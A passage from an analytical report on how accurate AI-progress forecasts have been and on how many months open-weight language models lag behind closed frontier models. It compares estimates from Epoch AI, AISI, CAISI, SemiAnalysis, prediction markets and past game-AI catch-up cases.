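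Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, although every question had at least 25. Forecasts made about two years ahead were also no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. It is unclear whether this holds over longer periods, because many of the long-range questions were still open.

In an earlier Metaculus series, top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. The questions were different, so the higher score does not show that selected forecasters predict better than a larger crowd.

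### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast where several AI measures would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 replied. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyse the survey, published the results for five benchmarks.

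| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. On Cybench, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 percentage points, and the actual gain was 47. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores in computer security because the scores might attract scrutiny.

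The overall forecast for FrontierMath was close to the final result only because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while o3 scored at most 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result.

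OSWorld scores are also hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year come from substantially different tests. A follower could appear to gain on the leader, or fall behind, because the two systems took different versions.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result. This is encouraging, but the hundreds of ranges covered only five results, so they are much weaker evidence than if each had covered a separate event.

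Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. Both groups were far less accurate about revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused some of the error, but probably only a small part.

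### Comparing methods on the same question

Brundage and the surveyed researchers both scored 0.21, but on different events. Different forecasters answered nearly the same question in only a few cases.

Brundage and Metaculus both forecast whether a human would defeat AlphaGo in 2017. In early January, Brundage gave this a 10% chance, though he specified a five-game match against a version similar to the one that beat Lee. Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) opened four days later and ended the year at 1%, but after accounting for timing, the crowd had little or no advantage over Brundage. Its baseline score over the year was 89.5, equivalent to a steady forecast of about 7%, and for much of that time forecasters knew that AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie.

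Forecasts about StarCraft II used different definitions of success. Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so before the deadline, but DeepMind didn't announce the wins until January 2019, so whether the event happened in time depends on which date counts. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. The 2016 survey asked about beating the best players and required the program to work from video of the screen. Metaculus' *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* set another standard, which no program had met by 30 November 2023. A forecast of success in 2019 would have been accurate for beating an ordinary professional, but at least four years too early for beating a top-ten player.

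## Open-weight and closed language models: the measured lag

In Go and Stratego, the followers had to match a leader that had stopped playing. The best closed language models are harder to match because their developers keep releasing stronger ones. Other companies, several of them Chinese, later release open-weight models that reach the same scores. These releases are the largest current record of followers reaching the earlier levels of a leader that keeps improving. Researchers measure the lag in the same ways as in games.

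Language models have played poker matches against GTO Wizard AI, and EBR-bench uses a complex board game to test whether they learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench in July. But the main estimates of the lag come from other tests, mostly of science, mathematics, programming and computer security.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI estimated the lag from its Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 and again in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* applies the threshold method to 17 benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only computer security. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests one Chinese model in several subjects.

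*Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis uses different benchmarks for each period of language-model history. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the blogger Raschka (2026) both use indexes from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Test | Open models or period | Lag in months |
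|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, internal tests | Computer security | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
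| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several subjects combined | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Tests of AI agents | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

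Different dates explain only part of the spread. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, appears in four of these estimates, and its lag ranges from 3.4 months to almost seven.

### Ties and waiting time

Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag in early 2026, four months and six months, differ only in how they treat near-ties. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by randomly resampling the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. An open model counted as level with an earlier closed leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher gives six months.

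The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI was 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had 153.5. Under the strict rule, K2.6 had not matched Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag was at least five months. Under the 5% rule, K2.6 had matched it if the 1.9-point difference is within the noise, and the lag was shorter. The 5% rule therefore favours the follower, especially when the data are poor, because noisier scores produce more ties.

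The gap in scores suggests that the longer figure is more accurate. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points between open-weight and closed models, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the highest ECI score among closed models rose from 150.0 (GPT-5) to 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, the leader takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

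An open model's lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and at 93 days on 3 December. If each leading open model starts three months behind and is replaced four months later, the lag averages five months over all days, even though it is only three months on each release day. Epoch AI's May estimate is an average over days, whereas yaroslavvb's figures are for release days.

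The October estimate again averaged the lag differently, using only the index levels that open models had already reached, so it excluded levels where they had not yet caught up. This change in method alone makes the rise from 3.5 months to 4 weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is also well within the first estimate's interval.

### One crossing, four answers

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, 130 days (4.3 months) before DeepSeek released R1. This gap is the lag only if R1 was as good as o1-preview, and whether it was depends on the test.

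| Test | First open model to match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks where R1 crossed the same thresholds | R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| SemiAnalysis's average for reasoning models | R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems | None by August 2025 | More than 11 |

Cloutier and colleagues rescaled each benchmark so that the best result of the period was 100, then averaged the results. On this average, R1 fell 12.1 points short, and DeepSeek's updated version of R1 closed the gap four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML even the updated version had not caught up with o1. Catch-up had still not been observed after 11 months, so the full length of that lag is unknown.

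The 4.3-month lag in the first row covers only the thresholds that R1 crossed. For the thresholds R1 missed, the lag was longer because it lasted until a later open model crossed them. Comparing a single pair of release dates therefore tends to understate the lag.

The measured lag depends just as much on which model is treated as the leader. On WeirdML, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year later. On the Progress Index, it was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024. These results are compatible because the frontier had moved little in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI designed GPT-4's immediate successors to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the closed leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared seven weeks later. This is the clearest case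 of parity in these data, though it depends on treating a difference of about two points as a tie.

Cloutier and colleagues claim that the time open models need to match the first closed model of each period has halved twice. If the first period starts with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, Llama 3.1 405B closed the first gap after about 20 months. Open models then took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the second period, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which began the third.

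But there are only three lags, and the last depends on which closed model is the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Starting from GPT-5.2, the lag last fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The researchers chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the start of reliable AI agents to it, which is a sensible reason but has little to do with measuring the highest score.

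### The choice of index

The measured lag for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, depends heavily on the index used. yaroslavvb finds the model level with Claude 3 Opus, a lag of 9.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues rate it about equal to GPT-4o, a lag of 7.5 months. On Epoch AI's index as published in October 2025, it scored above every closed model released before September 2024, a lag of about 3.5 months.

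One reason is that yaroslavvb applied the June 2026 index, whose tests are hard enough to separate the models of 2026, to every earlier model. Models from 2023 score low on all of these tests, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of these models is noisy. If two weak models differ by a point or two, chance can move the matching date by months.

SemiAnalysis avoids this by changing benchmarks between periods, but its three periods then can't be compared on a single scale. Raschka chose an index meant for comparisons over time. For R1, the index gives the same lag as counting days from o1-preview, which is mildly reassuring, but one agreement doesn't show that the index is accurate elsewhere.

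### Public and private tests

The largest difference in the table is within one study. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can find online, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It suggests that developers of open models filter benchmark questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more deliberately for the tests. Either would raise public scores without making the models equally good at new problems. The study also speculates that the lag on real work may be longer still, because closed laboratories have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

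The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning are private, and reasoning has the longest lag of any category. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in lag between public and private benchmarks comes from secrecy and how much from subject.

Leaks can also distort results on private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private set of mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. To test a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles, evaluators have to send the questions through its owner's service, so the owner could see them. If this access helped closed models, the lag measured on private tests is too long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard public test of academic knowledge, every case of an open model first reaching a score threshold relies on self-reported scores, which are probably too high. That would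 make the lag measured on public tests too short.

CAISI provides a more direct check because it gave the same models both a public and a private programming test. The public test, SWE-bench Verified, involves repairing real software, and the private one, PortBench, involves rewriting command-line programs in another language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
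| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0% | 78.0% |

Percentages near the top of a scale are hard to compare with those in the middle, so converting them to odds helps. CAISI does something similar for its overall ratings, which use the same scale as Elo. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. The larger gap on the private test fits the idea that open models do better on familiar questions. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't support it, because Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

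On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than four months before GLM-5.2. This undermines Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would mean a lag of two months or less.

### Missing tests, hosting and budgets

Some of the lag measured on private questions may come from how evaluators run the open models. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often avoid the developer's own service and use an outside host that promises not to store data. These hosts sometimes have unnoticed faults that lower a model's scores. *How far behind are open models?* names three of its private sources that use outside hosts for this reason.

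CAISI ruled out most such faults by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on servers it controlled. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to confirm that the set-up worked. Omitting a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered scores on the mathematics tests by 5–10%. The lag on the same index as GPT-5.2 was still about six months with these precautions, so poor hosting can't explain all of it.

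Missing test results are harder to correct for. In October 2025, Epoch AI said that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large because it lacked results for several new open models. Filling in missing results with scores from other sources can introduce another error. A reader of the 17-benchmark study pointed out that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2 and about 69% on the official one. That difference of about six points is larger than the spacing between the score thresholds that the study uses for most benchmarks.

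The token budget for each attempt can affect the measured lag more than any of these factors. According to the news site The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured the length of computer-security tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. It put open models 5.7 months behind. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) increased the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. The leading models' task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress at that pace. A comparison with unequal budgets could therefore hide the entire lag or double it.

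Models given the same token budget can differ widely in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of AISI's longest exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With equal spending, V4-Pro could make about 70 attempts for each one by Opus. Nobody reports an equal-spending test, but it would presumably show a shorter lag.

### Computer security

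In the first of AISI's two kinds of test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind was a long attack on a simulated network. The main exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leader in computer security. V4-Pro's lag on this exercise was therefore more than seven months, outside the range of 4 to 7 months that AISI gives as its main result.

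AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. In the second case, the longer lag would reflect general agent ability more than security skill.

CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2's security skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. Neither institute's result shows how long open models will take to match the closed models that came next. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Mythos Preview scored 57% on CAISI's test of building working attacks from known flaws, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

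In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months on AISI's short tasks, but Barry used a different index, so the difference doesn't prove that the lag grew over the summer.

### Is the lag growing?

The studies disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. yaroslavvb finds that it peaked with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. V3 and R1 came out 25 days apart, but whether a trend line rises or falls tends to depend on which one it starts from.

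AISI's estimate of the lag in security fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. It compared the same tasks over time, so this is the best evidence that the lag is shrinking, but it covers only one subject. Raschka's release-day lags for prominent models show no clear trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag has probably stayed between about two and ten months since the middle of 2024, and no trend within that range is consistent across the indexes.

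### The position in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model on the Progress Index was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, about the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, on 9 June. Ergo was therefore about 12 weeks further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

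The closed frontier gained roughly 14 points from June to September and another 31 by December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore further behind in points than its three-month lag would have implied at the leader's earlier pace. Open models have not yet reached 368, so their lag at that score is censored, meaning its full length is still unknown.

The gap is also wide on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests a few weeks before, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the new ones, so part of the gap may come from that change. Lags measured that autumn in narrower subjects were also longer than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for working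 out furniture assembly from photographs, in addition to Barry's 6 to 7 months for security.

All these figures use public release dates, but laboratories often finish a model long before releasing it. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. If developers of open models release theirs sooner after finishing them, their technical lag is up to a few months longer than the release dates suggest. Users who can only choose among released models still experience the shorter lag between releases.

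## Forecasts of when open-weight models would catch up

Few people have forecast a date for open-weight models catching up with closed ones, and the most precise of those dates has just passed. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to open models' lag on one index and found that the line reached zero on about 3 December 2026 (Dborin, 2026, in *Prediction*).

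### A straight line to zero

Dborin used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones. For each month, he took the best open model's score and looked up how long ago a closed model had first reached it. This lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024.

Open models had not reached parity, a lag of zero, by early December, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, had scored 57 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi's level at least three months before Dborin's date. Raschka's 93-day lag for 3 December on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index is consistent with this.

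To reach parity on time, open models had to improve much faster than closed ones. By yaroslavvb's count, they were 3.4 months behind in mid-June, so they needed to make about nine months of closed-model progress in five and a half months. If the two indexes are comparable, they made about six months of progress, going from the level closed models had reached in early March to the level they had reached by 1 September. A forecast that the lag would stay at 3.4 months would have been wrong by less than two weeks.

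The crossing date also depended heavily on which models were used to draw the trend line. On yaroslavvb's figures, DeepSeek V3 lagged by 9.8 months in December 2024 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 2.2 months in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. A line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2, which lagged by 3.4 months in June 2026, reaches zero in March 2027.

Dborin himself put little trust in the line. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. A rise of 0.8 months in each of the other 17 lags is enough to offset a fall of about 14 months in one. The flat line was closer to the December result than the falling one, although it was almost two months too high on the Progress Index.

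#### What a different test would have shown

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index while the forecast was pending. On 30 April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 and the best closed model at 60. By October the gap had narrowed to 3 points on version 4.3 of the index, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. On version 5, the gap was 12 points for the same generation of models.

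Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight in the new version of the index. It also added scientific research tasks, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Again, it is hard to separate the effect of keeping tests private from the effect of their subject matter. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, bet that the index was somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier, rather than that open models were closer to the frontier than ever. The revision is consistent with his view but doesn't prove it.

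Dborin's forecast fails on both versions, because open models were behind on both in October and the best closed score then rose by another 7 points. A forecast about a single test might have succeeded. Even a forecast of "parity in coding" would have had to name the test, because open models led on only one of the index's two coding tests in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than any closed model. On FrontierCode 2.0, the best open model scored 28% and the best closed model 46%.

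On Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, had 1488. If the points work like Elo ratings, people would prefer the leader's answer only about 56% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, still scored higher than Kimi K3, with 1503 points, so Kimi K3 was more than nine months behind. The rating gap is small because the top rating has risen slowly. Arena measures what people like, and its rankings differ from those of most ability tests.

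### Carlini's question about 2027

In November 2024 the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini published *You should forecast the future of AI*, a questionnaire of about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for a probability on half of the questions and a 90% range on the rest. He offered to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how accurate their answers were so far.

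One question asked for the delay between closed and open models in 2027. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, copied its wording into a market, Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*. The rule works like this:

1. Take the best open model and the date when people could first download it.
2. Find the earliest closed model that matched it, judged by average score on a diverse range of benchmarks.
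3. Take the date when a broad audience could first use that closed model, and count the time between the two dates.

Carlini wrote that open-weight models had caught up after a fairly consistent delay of 24 months since GPT-2, and gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B as the latest example. His own rule gives a delay of 16 months for that pair, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The delay is close to 24 months only if measured from when OpenAI finished GPT-4, which Cloutier and colleagues date to seven months before its release.

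Even a 16-month lag is too long if Llama 3.1 405B was better than the original GPT-4, because the rule then requires comparing it with a later closed model. A trader commenting on another market, Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, considered the Llama model fully level with an early GPT-4 Turbo. On Epoch AI's index, it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only a month old.

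| Closed starting point for Llama 3.1 405B | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, from when OpenAI finished it | about 23.5 |
| GPT-4, from its release | 16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 8 |
| Closed frontier on the Progress Index | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 1 |

The question's wording also allows two different measures of the delay. Suppose one closed model scores 50 in January, another scores 60 in July, and an open model scores 55 in September. The earliest closed model at least as good as the open one is from July, so the delay is two months. But the question also defines "matched" as scoring at least as high as the closed model. By that definition, the open model has matched only the January model, so the delay is eight months.

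#### What the answer can still be

The question is pending, but results from 2026 already limit the answer. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as the closed frontier of 1 September 2026. Any better open model must therefore match a closed model from about that date or later, so one released on the last day of 2027 could be at most 16 months behind. If no better open model appeared, the answer would stay at Kimi's 64 days even if closed models moved further ahead, because the lag is measured only up to the open model's release date.

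In the spring of 2026, the Manifold market gave a 50% chance that the delay would exceed six months, a 26% chance that it would exceed 12 months, and a 6% chance that it would exceed 24 months. The expected delay was 9.3 months. Very few people had bet, so these figures are weak evidence of what informed people thought. One commenter called a delay above 24 months "almost mathematically impossible", which now looks right, because even on a test where open models were ten months behind in late 2026, the delay could only just reach 24 months by the end of 2027.

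#### Ranges that could not all be right

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) compared his readers' 90% ranges and found a problem without waiting until 2027 for the results. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. No possible result lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the readers were bound to be wrong, even though each had claimed to be 90% sure. Any reader could have avoided this by answering 0 to 100%, which covers every possible result.

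On a single question, this would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because one surprising development can make most good forecasters wrong at once. Carlini found the same pattern across all the questions, which is much stronger evidence. Overconfidence also makes the mistaken premise about the delay more harmful. A reader who trusted the premise and answered 18 to 30 months will almost certainly be wrong, while one who answered zero to 30 months will probably be right.

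### Epoch AI's outlook and Llama 4

In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about one year behind and said that the lag might shrink if Meta released Llama 4 openly. Epoch gave no probability, so the forecast can't be scored, but readers can check whether Meta released the model openly.

Meta only partly met the condition. It released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 but withheld the weights of Behemoth, the largest. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that Meta later turned to a closed model, Muse Spark.

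How far open-weight models lag depends on the best one, whichever company makes it. Meta's Llama models had been the most prominent open ones until DeepSeek released R1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), so it was natural to build the outlook around Meta. But R1 shortened the lag even before Llama 4 came out. By late 2025 the leading open models were Chinese, and none of the new American ones were as good.

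It is less clear how much the lag shrank. Much of the apparent fall from a year to Epoch AI's October 2025 average of 3.5 months must come from measuring the lag differently. That average also covers nearly two years before the late-2024 outlook, and if the lag had been a year throughout that time, the average would have been far above 3.5 months.

Mozilla's figures suggest that open models caught up with closed models and then fell behind. Closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by 0.5 in August, and the gap was close to zero in February 2025, after R1's release. It has since widened to 3.3 points, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. On this measure, a forecast that open models would catch up by early 2025 was nearly right if catching up means briefly matching closed models, but wrong if it means staying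 level with them.

### Will open models stay a year behind?

The other Manifold market is on whether open AI will "remain at least one year behind" closed AI, a premise from the blogger Scott Alexander. In April 2026 traders gave this a 75% chance. The market closes in 2030.

The trader moozooh objected that open models were not a year behind to begin with. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, from November 2022, a lag of eight months. moozooh argued that the lag had never been longer since. R1 had reduced it to about four and a half months. Another trader, mitchellreynolds, replied that "one year" was only a rough indication, and that closed laboratories use their models internally for months before releasing them. moozooh answered that nobody knows how long Chinese laboratories hold theirs back either.

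Moozooh is mostly right judging by release dates and broad indexes, but the premise can still be defended with other measurements. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. Anthropic apparently waited about four months before releasing Fable. Adding that wait gives a lag of 12 to 14 months, but only if the developers of open models release theirs as soon as they finish them.

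The 75% is hard to reconcile with Manifold's other market, which at about the same time gave a 26% chance of a lag of more than 12 months in 2027. Both could be reasonable if the lag were likely to grow a lot between 2027 and 2030. It seems more likely that the markets were too small for trading to bring their odds into line, or that some traders were betting on how someone would eventually interpret the question. moozooh called the market unfalsifiable because it was unclear what the one-year figure was based on.

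This market and Carlini's questions are still open, as are several forecasts in Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), which are about use as much as ability. Lambert expects open models to gain a growing share of the market for repetitive automated tasks, which could happen even if they don't match closed models in ability. The analyst firm RedMonk also judges models by their usefulness, according to @IT. It considers the closed models of November 2025 good enough for much practical work, and thinks open models reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest. By that estimate, open models took five to eight months to reach a fixed level, not counting any progress closed models have made since.

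## Why some gaps closed in months and others stayed open

Past lags help a forecaster only if the next race resembles the earlier ones, so the forecaster needs to know why the lags differed. DeepSeek's R1 matched some of o1-preview's scores after about four months, while nobody has reported matching OpenAI Five, even after more than seven years. In the table, "paper" means the leader's team described its method without releasing the trained program.

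| Leader | Follower | Lag | What rivals could get | Computing power | Teams trying | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | PC programs such as Deep Fritz | 3 to 9 years | No program to run | Special chips against an eight-processor PC | Several | Indirect, through humans and rating lists |
| Rybka 3, 2008 | Houdini | 2 to 3 years | Program on sale, allegedly decompiled | Ordinary PCs | Several | Tournaments and rating lists |
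| Stockfish, 2021 | Fat Fritz 2 | Almost none | Code and network | Ordinary PCs | At least one | The Stockfish project's account |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Fine Art | At most 22 months | Paper | Unknown for Fine Art | Several | Indirect, through a handicap game |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | KataGo | 3 to 4 years | Paper | About 44 GPU-years for KataGo by 2022 | At least 10 | Guess from a chain of opponents |
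| AlphaZero (chess), 2017 | Stockfish, perhaps Leela earlier | At most 3½ years | Paper and 210 games | 5,000 TPUs against volunteers' computers | At least 3 | Indirect, mostly from Stockfish's own tests |
| DeepStack, 2016 | OpenHoldem's imitation | At most 4 years | Paper | Not compared | At least 3 | Weak, through Slumbot |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | SCC | At most 2 years, for beating professionals | Paper | Far less for SCC | At least 4 | Developers' report |
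| OpenAI Five, 2019 | None known | More than 7 years | Paper | Up to 1,536 GPUs to update the network | None known | Absence of a rival |
| DeepNash, 2022 | Ataraxos | At most 3 years 4 months | Paper | $3–4.5 million against under $8,000 | One known | Indirect, through humans |
| o1-preview, 2024 | R1 | 4.3 months or more | Paid service | Not compared | Many | Same tests, with conflicting results |
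| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | Paid service | Not compared | Many | One index |

Publishing a paper doesn't guarantee fast catch-up. DeepMind and OpenAI published papers on AlphaGo, AlphaStar, DeepNash and OpenAI Five, yet the lags range from less than two years to more than seven. Rivals can also catch up quickly without a paper. Developers of closed language models have revealed much less about their methods, but followers have matched those models' earlier performance fastest.

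Access to the leader's product looks more important. Rivals could copy Stockfish, reverse-engineer Rybka and query the language models, but nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaGo. However, the language models also had many paying customers, which attracted more rival teams and more money. Access, customers, teams and money would all shorten a lag, and they occur together in these cases, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Including the published paper, there are five explanations. Even if each is treated as only present or absent, they can combine in 32 ways, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them.

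Two followers of the same leader make a better comparison, because both could read the same paper. ELF and Leela Zero both started from the AlphaGo Zero paper, but ELF, which had Facebook's large computing cluster, was soon far ahead. Tencent's TStarBot-X team knew how AlphaStar worked but generated training data much more slowly, and had to change the method to make progress. Computing power therefore mattered in both Go and StarCraft II. It can't explain the lag in Stratego, because many universities could have afforded to train Ataraxos in 2022, even at the higher chip prices then. They lacked the better algorithm, or a reason to look for one.

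The lags in games and language models differ partly because of how they are measured. A language model can be shown to match an old score on the day it comes out, but the developers of a rival game system first have to arrange convincing matches, so several of the game lags are only upper limits. The leaders' jumps also differed in size. DeepMind may have been more than 1,000 Elo points ahead of every rival in Go in 2017, whereas the leading language models improve in smaller steps.

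### How followers gain

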